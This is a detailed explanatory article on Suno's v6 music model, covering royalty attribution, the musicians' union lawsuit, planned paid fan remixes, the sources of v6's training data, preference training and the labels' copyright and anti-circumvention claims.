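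Zhang and colleagues found that, with current estimation methods, fixed fees were better than royalties for nearly every creator in the audio experiment. Royalties based on bad estimates are risky, and most musicians need steady income. Creators with very recognisable styles would benefit from royalties if the estimates were better. The symbolic experiment led to the same conclusion.

These were small experiments, and the results may not carry over to a commercial model such as v6. Attribution might also work better for a company than for a person, because removing all of Warner's music would change a model far more than removing one singer's. That could help Suno divide money among its licensors, but it wouldn't help Warner divide its share among its artists. The results don't count against revenue sharing itself, because Warner could divide a percentage of Suno's income by plays or number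 of recordings without estimating anyone's influence.

Suno hasn't said that it uses attribution, and it may have little reason to. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, a platform that cares only about profit pays fixed fees and no royalties, because with royalties it would have to pay creators extra to accept the risk. Artists would also find it hard to check the attribution scores without access to v6. And if Brody is right that much of the improvement in v6 comes from its design and tuning, the companies would still have to agree on how much of v6's revenue was due to the music.

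### The musicians' union lawsuit

Kyncl's promise to "artists and songwriters" doesn't clearly include session musicians, who play on other artists' recordings, usually for a union-scale fee. The American Federation of Musicians, which says it represents 70,000 musicians in the United States and Canada, sued Warner and Universal in New York on 5 June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians' lawsuit*, the union wants a share of the AI licensing revenue and the copyright settlements. Only the claims against Warner concern Suno, because Universal's deal is with Udio.

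In its lawsuit, the American Federation of Musicians relies on the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, its contract with the record companies. Article 21(a) requires a label to pay the musicians and notify the union when it uses their recording for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover. The union's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (24 July 2026) argues that AI training is such a "new use" and alleges that the labels paid the musicians nothing and never told the union which recordings they had licensed. Because the deals are secret, much of the complaint's account of them is based on press releases and the union's own beliefs.

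Under Article 21(a), the musicians get what they would have earned if they had originally made the recording for the new purpose, under whichever union agreement covers that purpose. If a label licenses a record for a film, for instance, it can look up the rates in the union's film agreement. But the union has no agreement for AI training, as its lawyer conceded at a hearing on 21 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*. Universal's lawyers argue that a payment based on an agreement that doesn't exist "is no payment at all".

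Warner makes the same argument, and adds that nobody could have had Suno in mind when the parties signed the contract in March 2023. It says the union is trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", because the two sides are already bargaining over AI payments in their next contract. Neither label argues that musicians should never benefit. At the hearing, Universal's lawyer agreed with Judge Edgardo Ramos that the company had to work out with the musicians how they would benefit.

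The judge's comments gave both sides some encouragement. He asked why the labels, if they were profiting from the music, shouldn't pay its authors, but he also compared the dispute to sampling in rap, which he said the industry had resolved through negotiation.

The union replied on 4 September, in a filing covered by Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. It argues that Article 21(a) is ambiguous, and that a plausible reading is enough for the case to proceed at this stage. It also says that the contract's sampling rules set a rate for some of what the labels licensed, because those rules apply when someone digitally stores a piece of a record in order to play it within a new song. The sampling argument seems weak for v6, because although training copies recordings into a computer, a typical output is newly generated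 sound that doesn't play any of them back.

The claim about notice looks stronger, because a duty to inform the union doesn't depend on a rate. Warner denies that this duty exists where no union agreement covers the use. The union answers that a label could then escape the rule by never giving notice. If the union won only on this point, musicians might not get any money, but they could learn which of their recordings Warner had licensed to Suno, which would help them in negotiations.

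Judge Ramos paused the exchange of evidence while he considers whether to dismiss the case. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that he was still reviewing the motions on 15 September, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December. Houghton writes that the labels keep 100 percent of the AI money, but gives no source, and Kyncl has promised artists and songwriters a share. Houghton adds that Warner and Universal might have to disclose their AI deals and the recordings they handed over if the case goes ahead. Musicians could then learn much of what the companies have kept secret about payments.

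On 20 October the American Federation of Musicians launched a public campaign for the right to refuse AI training, for credit, and for payment from both AI use and licensing deals, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026). The union's own *Human Made Human Paid* (2026) gave 3 November as the date for resuming contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. Neither side had announced an agreement by early December. A new contract could set a rate for AI training, but unless it also covered earlier deals, session musicians might still get nothing from the money Suno has already paid Warner.

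## The planned paid fan remixes

The revenue that Suno shares with its licensors comes from songs that aren't based on any particular artist. Suno also plans products that let fans use the music or voice of an artist they like, and it would pay that artist. At the v6 launch, Shulman described these products as "opt-in experiences built around individual artists". Brody told Axios that they are "phase two" of Suno's industry partnerships. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

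### What Suno has announced

Press coverage such as The Rundown's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) calls these products remixes. Suno's announcement does not use that term for them. It fits Brody's phrase in Music Business Worldwide, "derivative experiences", because a derivative work in copyright law is based on an existing work. But the products could also include new songs in an artist's voice that don't reuse any of the artist's music.

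The Rundown points out that the launch date, the price and the formula for paying artists are open. Complete Music Update expects Suno to keep the remixes on a closed platform while ordinary songs remain downloadable, but Suno hasn't confirmed this.

No artist has publicly joined the paid products. Ali Gatie has come closest by letting fans change the lyrics and production style of his songs on Suno. He told Axios that this would be a great benefit to artists "if there is a way to monetize it", so Suno probably doesn't pay him for it yet.

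Gatie may be using a function that is open to everyone. Suno's *Remix FAQ's* says users can already cover, extend or change the speed of each other's songs, or reuse the prompts, and each new version links back to the original. *How do I enable or disable Remixes?* explains that new songs allow this unless the user turns it off, although at first only people with the link can find the songs. Suno promises to leave artists out unless they agree, which is a stronger form of consent than it gives its own users.

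On 2 December Suno opened a set of more than 40 holiday songs to remixing on every plan. Users can change the style, write new words to the old melody, add a voice or combine two songs, according to Suno's *Remix the holiday classics* (2026). A paid fan remix would probably need much the same functions. The melodies and words of the three songs Suno names, "Jingle Bells", "Silent Night" and "The Twelve Days of Christmas", are old enough to be out of copyright. Permission is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle to paid fan remixes than the editing tools.

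Suno would also have to make exceptions to its safeguards against imitating known artists. It could fine-tune a copy of v6 on a participating singer's recordings, much as it does for subscribers' custom models, or give the model the original track for each remix. Suno hasn't said which method it will use.

### Why a remix differs in law from a new song

The owner of a copyright has the exclusive right to make derivative works, such as a new arrangement of a song. Suno's defence in court is that the songs its models generate are new. It couldn't argue that about a remix, because fans want to recognise the original in it. Even if the courts decide that training is fair use, Suno will need permission for the remixes. An occasional parody might be fair use, but that wouldn't protect a service that sells remixes of a whole catalogue.

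The permissions needed depend on what the user does. Changing a track's speed alters the recorded sounds, so it needs permission for both the recording and the composition. A cover consists of newly generated sound, so under section 114(b) the output needs permission only for the composition, though Suno may have to copy the original recording onto its servers to work from it.

### One remix and the permissions it needs

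Suppose a fan wants a version of "I Feel for You" for her sister's wedding. Prince wrote the song and released it in 1979, and Chaka Khan's hit version came out on Warner's label in 1984. The fan asks Suno to keep Khan's chorus, replace the band with bluegrass musicians, and add a verse the fan has written about the couple, sung in a copy of Khan's voice. This example is hypothetical, as nobody has announced that the song will be available.

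1. **The recording.** The chorus comes straight from the 1984 record, so Suno needs permission from its owner, presumably Warner. Warner's existing licence for training doesn't necessarily allow remixes, and Khan's contract may give her a say.
2. **The composition.** The chorus uses Prince's melody and words, and the new verse uses his melody. In 2016 his estate appointed Universal's publishing company to manage his songs. If it still does, Suno needs a licence from a group that is suing it.
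3. **The voice and name.** Khan would appear to sing words that she never sang. State laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protect her voice, so Suno needs her consent. It also needs her consent to sell the remix under her name. Warner's 2025 announcement promised its artists a choice about both.

Section 115 of the Copyright Act lets anyone record an ordinary cover of a released song without asking the publisher, in return for a royalty set by law. The musician may adapt the song to their own style but can't change its basic melody or fundamental character, so a bluegrass arrangement might be acceptable but a new verse probably isn't. Section 115 also gives no right to reuse Khan's recording.

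Khan's record samples Stevie Wonder's "Fingertips", a Motown recording that now belongs to Universal. If the fan kept the samples, Suno might also need permission from the owners of that recording and its composition. Suppose each rights holder independently agrees to 80 percent of requests. The chance that all three original rights holders agree is 0.8³, or 51 percent, and the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

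Suno would normally ask to license a whole catalogue at once, but that isn't enough for a song that another company partly controls. Suno could most easily start with musicians who write, sing and own their music, as many TuneCore artists do, because one person can give every consent. Famous songs would attract more fans but are often harder to clear.

### Who owns a Suno song

Under the terms in force since 3 September, Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers its rights in "any Output owned by Suno" that they generate. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, quotes the clause in its record *Suno Terms of Service* (2026). Suno doesn't promise that any copyright exists in that output.

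After the Warner settlement, Suno said in its guidance that subscribers "generally are not considered the owner of the songs", according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. But in September, Brody told Music Business Worldwide that paying subscribers do own their music. Subscribers can sell the songs they download on a paid plan, but without a copyright they may be unable to stop others from copying those songs.

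The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result to make them its author. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, because the user is in effect generating more random results and choosing from them. But people can claim copyright in anything they wrote themselves that is still recognisable in the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. The Office left detailed edits to be judged case by case.

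The Pro subscriber who made a song about a lighthouse keeper probably has no copyright in the lyrics or the tune, because Suno generated both. Asking for a gospel choir probably didn't change that, since the request was only another prompt. She would own the lyrics if she had written them herself, and she could probably claim the melody if she had hummed it into a voice memo. Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) attributes this "authorship gap" to the way companies design their products. A single text box makes songs easy to generate but gives users little opportunity to contribute anything they could own.

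### Who would own a remix

When one Suno user remixes another's song, both users already own the result "jointly and equally", if any copyright exists in it, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Remix Output Jointly Owned with Remixer* (2026). That is reasonable between two hobbyists, but if the same rule applied to the wedding song, a fan would own half of whatever copyright existed in a new version of a hit, which a record company is very unlikely to accept.

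Brody has said that ownership will differ for products based on participating artists, "because it's no longer original music creation". He didn't say how. Without a special agreement, US law would probably divide the wedding remix like this:

| Part of the remix | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Chorus from the 1984 record | The owner of the recording keeps its rights |
| Prince's melody and words | Whoever controls the composition keeps their rights |
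| The fan's new words | The fan owns them |
| Generated bluegrass backing | Possibly no copyright |
| Copy of Khan's voice | No copyright in the voice itself, but Khan can control its commercial use |

A fan who makes a remix gets no rights in the original song. At most she gets a copyright in what she added, and the law doesn't protect any part of the remix that uses existing material unlawfully. Suno could also require her to sign over her contribution before she starts. The simplest arrangement for the rights holders would be to let her play and share the remix on Suno without owning or selling it. A paying subscriber would then have fewer rights in a remix of a famous song than in an ordinary Suno song.

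### Spotify's covers and remixes tool

Spotify is planning a similar tool, which will make new versions of existing songs rather than entirely new songs. It also had no reported launch by early December. According to Music Business Worldwide, Spotify made its first deal for the tool with Universal in May 2026 and added Merlin on 4 August. *Spotify has roped the indie publisher Kobalt into its AI platform* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Kobalt had joined by 13 August. Believe and TuneCore followed on 20 October.

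| | Suno's artist-based products | Spotify's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Not announced | Premium subscribers who buy an add-on |
| Where people can play the results | Not announced | On Spotify, including on free accounts |
| How artists earn | Payment for taking part, formula not announced | Royalties when people stream the results, rate not announced |
| Partners | Warner, BMG and Believe | Universal, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe |
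| Reported launch by early December 2026 | No | No |

Spotify is considering charging Premium subscribers an extra $4 to $5 a month for the remix tool, according to a Financial Times report covered by Sharma (2026) in *Spotify could make Premium subscribers pay $5 more a month*. The company reportedly hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps around the Grammy Awards in February. Every million subscribers who bought it would bring in $48 million to $60 million a year, before Spotify took its share. Spotify had announced no price or date by 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Weighs a $4-to-$5 Monthly Fee for AI Remix Tool, FT Reports* (2026).

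The same article says that Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner. To offer the wedding remix, Spotify would need Warner's permission to use the recording, though it may already have rights to the composition if its Universal deal covers publishing. Suno has a relationship with Warner but may lack rights to the composition. Kyncl's September note to staff, obtained by Axios, lists Spotify among Warner's partners, along with Udio, Klay and Stability, so he seems to expect an agreement.

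Only people who buy the add-on will be able to make remixes, but everyone on Spotify will be able to hear them for free, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*. A remix could therefore compete with the original on the same service.

Whether an artist gains from a remix depends on its royalty rate and on how many remix plays replace plays of the original. Suppose the artist earns 1 cent for every play of the original and half a cent for every play of the remix. If 30 of every 100 remix plays replace plays of the original, the artist earns 50 cents and loses 30, for a net gain of 20 cents. If 60 do, the artist loses 10 cents overall. The artist gains only if the remix rate, as a fraction of the normal rate, is higher than the fraction of remix plays that replace plays of the original.

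Remix royalties don't depend on attribution, because the source song is already known. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports that each remix will also link to the original track and artist. The companies still have to divide the money among the rights holders in the recording and the composition, and possibly the fan.

Believe's agreement with Spotify also has clearer rules on consent than its agreement with Suno. Artists and labels first decide whether to let Believe or TuneCore consider them for AI programmes. Those who agree then receive details of the Spotify tool and decide separately whether to join it. Under TuneCore's August rules, by contrast, artists who missed the second message could be included by default. If Believe uses the Spotify process for Suno's artist-based products, artists who don't reply will not be included.

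## What v6 was trained on

Suno has described v6's training data mostly in interviews. Shulman's launch post said that Suno had developed v6 with its industry partners, but didn't describe the data. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on music licensed from the partners and data from users, with nothing from Universal or Sony. He put more weight on the team's technical research and its knowledge of what users want. Warner chose which recordings to supply, so a Warner singer's recordings may have been used to train v6 even if the singer turns down the remix products.

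### The meanings of "from scratch"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and Suno claims only two of them.

| Meaning | What it would require | Suno's position |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Training starts from random values, not from those of an earlier model | Claimed |
| New data | The training collection differs from the old one | Claimed, but the two may overlap |
| No influence from earlier models | Nothing that Suno learned from the earlier models shapes v6 | Not claimed |

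A developer can make a new model cheaply by further training an old model's weights, the values adjusted during training. The new model then keeps most of what the old one had learned. Brody's statement rules out this method, at least for the main model, but Suno's system has other parts, such as the codec that compresses the sound. If Suno kept the codec from v5.5, part of v6 would still depend on the old recordings. This would matter less than keeping the main model's weights, since a codec learns to compress sound rather than to compose music.

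Brody said only that the new collection of training data is "different". Warner sued Suno in 2024 because it believed Suno had copied its recordings, so both collections probably included some of the same tracks, which were unlicensed in the first and licensed in the second.

His exclusion of Universal and Sony presumably covers only recordings that those companies own. Excluding all music in which they have rights would be hard. For example, Chaka Khan's Warner hit "I Feel for You" samples a Motown recording that belongs to Universal. Nobody has said whether Warner supplied that track, but if it did, Suno trained v6 on music in which Universal has rights.

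Brody told Axios that v6 incorporates technical and preference learnings from Suno's earlier models. Some of this is ordinary engineering knowledge, such as which designs fail. Preference data is a closer link because it records users' reactions to songs from the earlier models. Suno admitted in a court filing, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*, that it trained those models on tens of millions of recordings "gathered from publicly available sources". Universal and Sony start from the preference data when they argue that v6 inherits the earlier models' infringement.

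### The catalogues in v6 at launch

Warner's catalogue was probably the only licensed one that v6 had been trained on by launch day. Axios reported that Suno had used Warner's music and user data, and was only then starting to add music from BMG and from participating Believe artists. Shulman likewise said on a Billboard podcast that Suno had so far trained v6 only on Warner's data, according to Schwarzkopp's article in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten* (2026).

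MusicRadar disagrees, listing recordings from both Warner and BMG among the training data. The dates make BMG's inclusion less likely. Suno announced the BMG agreement 28 days before the launch, so unless BMG had handed over its music earlier, Suno would have had only that long to prepare the recordings, train on them and test the result. Suno's FAQ may have caused the confusion, because it names Warner and BMG as partners in the release without specifying whose music Suno used for training.

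Suno therefore added Warner's catalogue first, with BMG's and Believe's following. It hasn't announced that it has finished adding BMG's or Believe's. People who judged v6 in its first days were probably hearing a model trained on one major label's recordings.

### How to add music to a trained model

To add music to a model, Suno has to train on the new recordings and change the model's weights or add new ones, because a trained model contains no list of songs. Suno hasn't disclosed how it does this.

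The simplest way to add BMG's recordings would be to continue training v6 from its current weights. If Suno used only BMG's recordings, v6 would probably get better at BMG's music and worse at everything else, because the same weights serve both. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they limit it by mixing old recordings with the new ones. Suppose Warner supplied 500,000 recordings and BMG 50,000 (both numbers are invented), and Suno trains v6 on another 200,000 examples, half from each company. Each BMG recording is used twice on average, while four in five of Warner's aren't used. Training again from scratch, with four passes over all 550,000 recordings, would take 2.2 million examples, eleven times as many.

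Suno could also leave v6's weights alone and train a small set of extra ones to go with them. In a common version of this, low-rank adaptation, a block of weights *W* becomes

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner blocks. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 between them, which is less than 1 percent as many. This is cheap, but it suits a subscriber's custom model or one singer's voice better than a catalogue of BMG's size, because so few weights can't store very much.

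The most thorough option would be for Suno to retrain from scratch on the larger collection and release the result under the same name. Alternatively, "adding" BMG's recordings in September may only have meant preparing them for a later training run.

### What Suno means by user data

Suno has described the user data in several ways that don't obviously agree. It told Music Business Worldwide that user data meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. That answer doesn't clearly exclude training on songs that subscribers generated with v5.5, which are neither uploads nor preferences.

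Shulman seems to have gone further on the Billboard podcast. In *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, Schwarzkopp (2026) paraphrases him as saying that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of the earlier versions. The podcast was out by 10 September, so he wasn't replying to the lawsuit of 18 September. Yet Schwarzkopp also reports that, in the same interview, Shulman described the training data as exclusively licensed "partner data".

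A French article and a Taiwanese one report Suno's reply to the lawsuit differently. In Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), Suno says it trained v6 on licensed content, users' creations and its own work. In 葉's *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (2026), Suno says it used partners' content, community interactions and what its team had learned. These look like translations of the same statement. "Interactions" could mean preference data and "creations" suggests songs, but the difference may come from the translators.

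The broadest description of Suno's training data is in its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*. Since 1 January 2026, the California law AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative models, according to the law firm Weil's guide *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). Suno lists users' content, records of their activity, "certain other licensed content" and descriptions from language models. The company says the collection contains over 100 million music files and that it also uses synthetic (machine-generated) data. The disclosure is undated and names no model, so it may predate v6. The law also covers new models, so Suno presumably has to publish another disclosure if this one doesn't apply to v6.

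The word "other" in that list implies that Suno counts users' content as licensed, because users grant it a licence when they accept the terms of service. By that definition, Shulman could call v6 fully licensed even if Suno had trained it on millions of songs from v5.5. According to Axios, the Warner settlement required a new model built on "fully-licensed material". It isn't publicly known whether Warner understood this to include users' songs.

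The disclosure also appears to cover more than the partners' music, because 100 million files is roughly the size of Spotify's whole catalogue and far more than Warner could have supplied. Most of the files must therefore be users' songs or recordings that Suno collected for the earlier models, although the disclosure doesn't mention scraping music.

### What the terms of service allow

Suno's terms would permit almost any of these uses of its users' songs. The version in force since 3 September, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, gives Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over "any and all Content" for purposes that include improving its models. "Content" covers both what users submit and what they generate. Under the same terms, Suno assigns songs to the subscribers who made them but keeps the right to train on them.

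ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the licence in the May version also lets Suno copy, modify, distribute and make derivative works from the content. In another clause ConductAtlas quotes, users agree that Suno may use their submissions to "train, develop, fine-tune or otherwise improve" its models without further permission or payment to anyone. Suno's privacy notice, also quoted by ConductAtlas, adds users' activity and their chats with the service to this material.

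Suno says that it didn't train v6 on subscribers' uploads, but this doesn't bind it when it trains v7. Its terms allow it to train indefinitely on songs that subscribers wrote and uploaded themselves, and closing an account doesn't withdraw the permission. A subscriber who uploads a Whitney Houston track can't give Suno permission to train on it because she has no rights in it. Any use of uploads for training would therefore depend on how well Suno screens them.

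Companies often claim more rights than they need, so broad terms don't prove that Suno uses every right they grant. Most of Suno's statements are consistent with each other, given how preference training works.

### Preference training step by step

Suno hasn't published its training method. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models on preference data, so the standard method for language models is a reasonable guide.

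The method needs a second model, which takes in a prompt and a song and gives the song a score, *r*, for how much users are likely to enjoy it. For two songs, A and B, the standard formula turns the scores into the probability that a user prefers A:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

Only the difference between the scores matters:

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that the user prefers A |
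|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Take a user who asked v5.5 for a soul ballad and got two versions:

1. She plays both and downloads B. Suno records that she preferred B. It says that it uses "signals" of this kind but hasn't listed them, so the download is a guess.
2. The scoring model had given A 1.2 and B 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means that it predicted a 69 percent chance of her choosing A.
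3. The training program corrects the scores in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, A falls by 0.069 and B rises by the same amount, which reduces the predicted chance for A to 66 percent. If she had chosen A, as predicted, the correction would have been only 0.031.
4. After millions of choices, the scoring model can estimate how much users would like a song that nobody has heard.
5. The new model, v6, generates ballads of its own. The scoring model scores them, and the training program adjusts v6's weights to make the high-scoring kinds more likely, within a limit on how far v6 may move.

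The program adjusts the scoring model's weights rather than the two scores directly, so the user's choice also changes the scores of similar ballads.

Training the scoring model requires both songs as well as the record of which one somebody preferred. Suno could therefore limit itself to preference data, as it told Music Business Worldwide, and still train the scoring model on outputs of the earlier models, which would fit Shulman's remark on the podcast. With this method, v6 learns only from the scores given to its own songs and doesn't learn to reproduce the old ones.

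Training on people's choices between songs gives a model much less information per example than training on the songs themselves. A choice between two songs carries at most one bit. EnCodec, the Meta codec that Suno used in Bark, represents each second of audio with 600 codes of ten bits each, so a three-minute song takes about a million bits. Hundreds of millions of choices can still give a detailed picture of what people enjoy.

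Two other methods would tie v6 more closely to the earlier models, because it would learn directly from audio they had generated. Direct preference optimisation does without the scoring model and makes the song that the user favoured more probable and the other one less probable. Suno could also add the most popular outputs to the training collection and treat them like any other recordings. That would be a form of distillation, which Universal and Sony accuse Suno of using. Shulman's mention of reinforcement learning suggests the scoring-model method, but he was speaking before v6 came out and wasn't describing it.

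The link to the earlier models should weaken over time. Users have been choosing between v6 songs since September. If they still generate 7 million songs a day, that makes 3.5 million pairs a day, or about 300 million by early December, though not every pair yields a clear preference. Suno also has a technical reason to switch to the newer choices, because a scoring model trained on v5.5's songs will be less reliable on v6 songs that are unlike them. But the newer choices can't have affected the first version of v6, which Suno tuned before the public had used it.

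### Whether v6 needed Universal's and Sony's recordings

Brody says v6 could improve without the two largest major labels because design and tuning matter more than data. Outsiders don't know whether v6 improved, but Suno very likely does, since Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the company measures how often people prefer one model to another. He gave 10 or 15 percent as examples of the advantage a new model might have, and added that its size doesn't reliably predict how much users will like the model.

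Research on other music models makes the explanation plausible. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet et al., 2023) describes MusicGen, which Meta trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music. Google had trained a competing model, MusicLM, on 280,000 hours, but listeners in Meta's tests rated MusicGen's clips higher. The models also differed in design, which somewhat supports Brody. However, MusicGen made short instrumental clips, so the result may not apply to full songs with singing.

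The evidence on tuning is more direct. In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron and colleagues at Google DeepMind tuned MusicLM on 300,000 choices that users had made between pairs of clips. People preferred the tuned model to the original, so tuning improved the results without a larger music collection. At 3.5 million pairs a day, Suno's users could supply that many choices in about two hours. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno couldn't have developed the techniques it uses without preference data on such a scale.

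Losing data would still have a cost. In language models, the part of the error that more data can remove tends to shrink as a power of the amount of data, *D*:

error above the minimum ∝ 1 / *D*ᵇ

If *b* were 0.3 for music, which is close to some estimates for language, losing half the data would multiply this part of the error by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23 percent. Better design and tuning might make up for that. Shulman also says that Suno's models are fairly small, and small models generally gain less from more data. Nobody outside Suno knows the value of *b* for music, or how much smaller the new collection is.

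An average can also hide gaps in particular styles. Suno could learn a good deal about soul without Universal's Motown recordings, because Warner owns Atlantic, where Aretha Franklin made many of her best-known records. A style that Universal or Sony recorded and Warner mostly ignored would be a bigger problem. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno's models were very good at pop and country, and suggested that this might be because those genres are more formulaic. A comparison based on pop songs could therefore miss most of the quality lost by training on a smaller collection.

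The biggest problem with Brody's claim is that v6 had help from Universal's and Sony's music. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), Suno conceded in 2024 that its training recordings presumably included the two companies' music. The models trained on those recordings then attracted the users whose choices Suno used to tune v6, and gave its engineers years of practice. At most, v6 suggests that Suno no longer needs the recordings, which doesn't establish that it could have reached this point without them. Suno also has a financial reason to play down the data's importance, because the less recordings contribute to a model, the less Suno should have to pay for them.

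Suno could test part of this by tuning a second copy of v6 with only the choices users have made since September. If listeners liked that copy as much as the released version, Suno would not have needed the preference data from the earlier models.

### What outsiders cannot verify

Several parts of Suno's account depend entirely on its word:

- whether every part of v6, including the codec, started from random weights
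- which recordings Warner supplied, and how many
- whether Suno trained v6 on users' uploads or on songs from the earlier models
- how it kept Universal's and Sony's recordings out of any user audio it did use
- whether BMG's and Believe's music is now in the models.

Listening to v6's songs doesn't reveal much about what it was trained on. A song might sound like a Universal act because the model trained on similar records in Warner's catalogue. Researchers sometimes test whether a model was trained on a particular recording by checking if it gives that recording a higher probability than comparable ones. Suno's customers can't run this test because they get only the finished songs, not the probabilities.

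Inspecting the training collection would be far more reliable. Universal and Sony inspected the one used for earlier models after gaining access through the 2024 lawsuit. They used Audible Magic's fingerprinting to look for their music and then asked the court to add 61,026 recordings to the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*. The same check on v6 could quickly find any of their recordings that Suno had left in. It wouldn't reveal what v6 had learned from v5.5, because a newly generated song normally matches no fingerprint in a label's database. Suno is unlikely to volunteer for the check, since it asked the court to keep even the size of its earlier training collection secret, citing the risk of competitive harm.

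## The 2024 lawsuit over the earlier models

Universal and Sony could inspect the music used to train Suno's earlier models because they were already suing the company over its use. They and Warner, the three major labels, sued in Massachusetts in June 2024 through their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America. In August 2024, Suno replied that any copying was fair use. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV hasn't ruled on that defence, and under the latest known schedule he is unlikely to rule before the summer of 2027.

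### What the labels claim

The case concerns recordings, not compositions. The labels listed 560 recordings that they say Suno copied for training, and described the list as a sample. They bring one infringement claim for recordings first made on or after 15 February 1972 and another for older ones, which a separate federal statute protects. The current version of their case is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 25 August under the name of UMG Recordings, a Universal company.

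The labels use Suno's outputs as evidence of what it trained on. Section 114(b) allows imitation of a recording's sound, so they don't claim that the outputs infringe unless the evidence shows that the outputs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of the recordings. In UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), a longer version that Saylor didn't accept, the labels describe giving Suno the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll that didn't name Chuck Berry. They list 29 outputs that resemble the song, including one that follows the original melody almost exactly for two lines.

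A model could have learned that melody from a cover version, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Suno copied Berry's own recording. Producer tags, the short signature sounds that some producers put on their records, are better evidence. One output began with CashMoneyAP's tag, although the prompt didn't mention him.

Warner settled and left the case in November 2025. Press reports still give the total as 560 recordings, but the original list included Warner recordings, such as Michael Bublé's "Sway", so the number still in dispute may be lower.

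### What Suno has admitted about its training data

Suno said in its first answer, in August 2024, that its training data included essentially all "music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. It put the total at tens of millions of recordings, presumably including some of the labels', but didn't say where it had found them.

The labels learned where Suno got its audio through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must answer the other's questions and hand over evidence. In May 2025, Suno told them that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free programs such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. The labels say that in September 2025 the music publishers' body ICMP gave the magazine Billboard datasets that also showed the downloading.

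In its answer to the amended complaint on 1 September 2026, Suno admitted that it had used YT-DLP to get training audio from YouTube, Music Business Worldwide reported. The labels no longer have to prove this. In GEMA's case in Munich, nobody disputed that Suno had trained v3.5 and v4 on the six songs at issue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

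The labels also examined the collection themselves, in secured rooms at the offices of Suno's lawyers. They say that Audible Magic's fingerprinting found millions of matches with their recordings.

Suno still denies that similarities between its outputs and famous records reveal its training data. But given the admissions and the matches, the case now depends much more on whether the law allowed Suno to copy the labels' music than on whether it did so.

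### How YouTube's rolling cipher works

Every YouTube video has two web addresses. One is for the page that the viewer sees, and the other, which the viewer doesn't see, is for the media file that plays on it. According to the labels, YouTube scrambles the file's address and changes the method from time to time, which is why they call it a "rolling cipher". A simplified version might work like this:

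1. A viewer opens the page, and YouTube sends the video player a scrambled code, such as k7f2q9.
2. The player's current instructions are to reverse the code and then swap its first and third characters, which gives 2q9f7k.
3. The player requests the file using the new code. YouTube recognises it and sends the music.
4. Later, YouTube changes the instructions, and any outside program that relied on the old ones stops working.

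A stream-ripping program finds the file without using YouTube's player and saves a permanent copy. YouTube lets paying subscribers download music, but only in a restricted form.

### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects digital locks. It distinguishes access controls, which stop people from reaching a work, from copy controls, which stop them from copying it.

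| Type of control | Breaking it | Supplying tools made to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden by section 1201(a) | Forbidden by section 1201(a) |
| Copy control | Not forbidden by section 1201 | Forbidden by section 1201(b) |

Someone who breaks a copy control to copy a work may infringe copyright, but can defend the copying as fair use. The labels accuse Suno of breaking an access control, and argue that fair use is no defence to that. If they are right, Suno could defeat the claim over training and still lose the one over downloads. Suno's lawyers called the claim over downloads "a gambit" to get around fair use.

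The claim became more attractive to the labels after a 2025 case about books. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that Judge William Alsup ruled Anthropic's training on books was fair use but let the authors' claims over pirated copies proceed. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that the labels want to prove that Suno's copies were pirated too.

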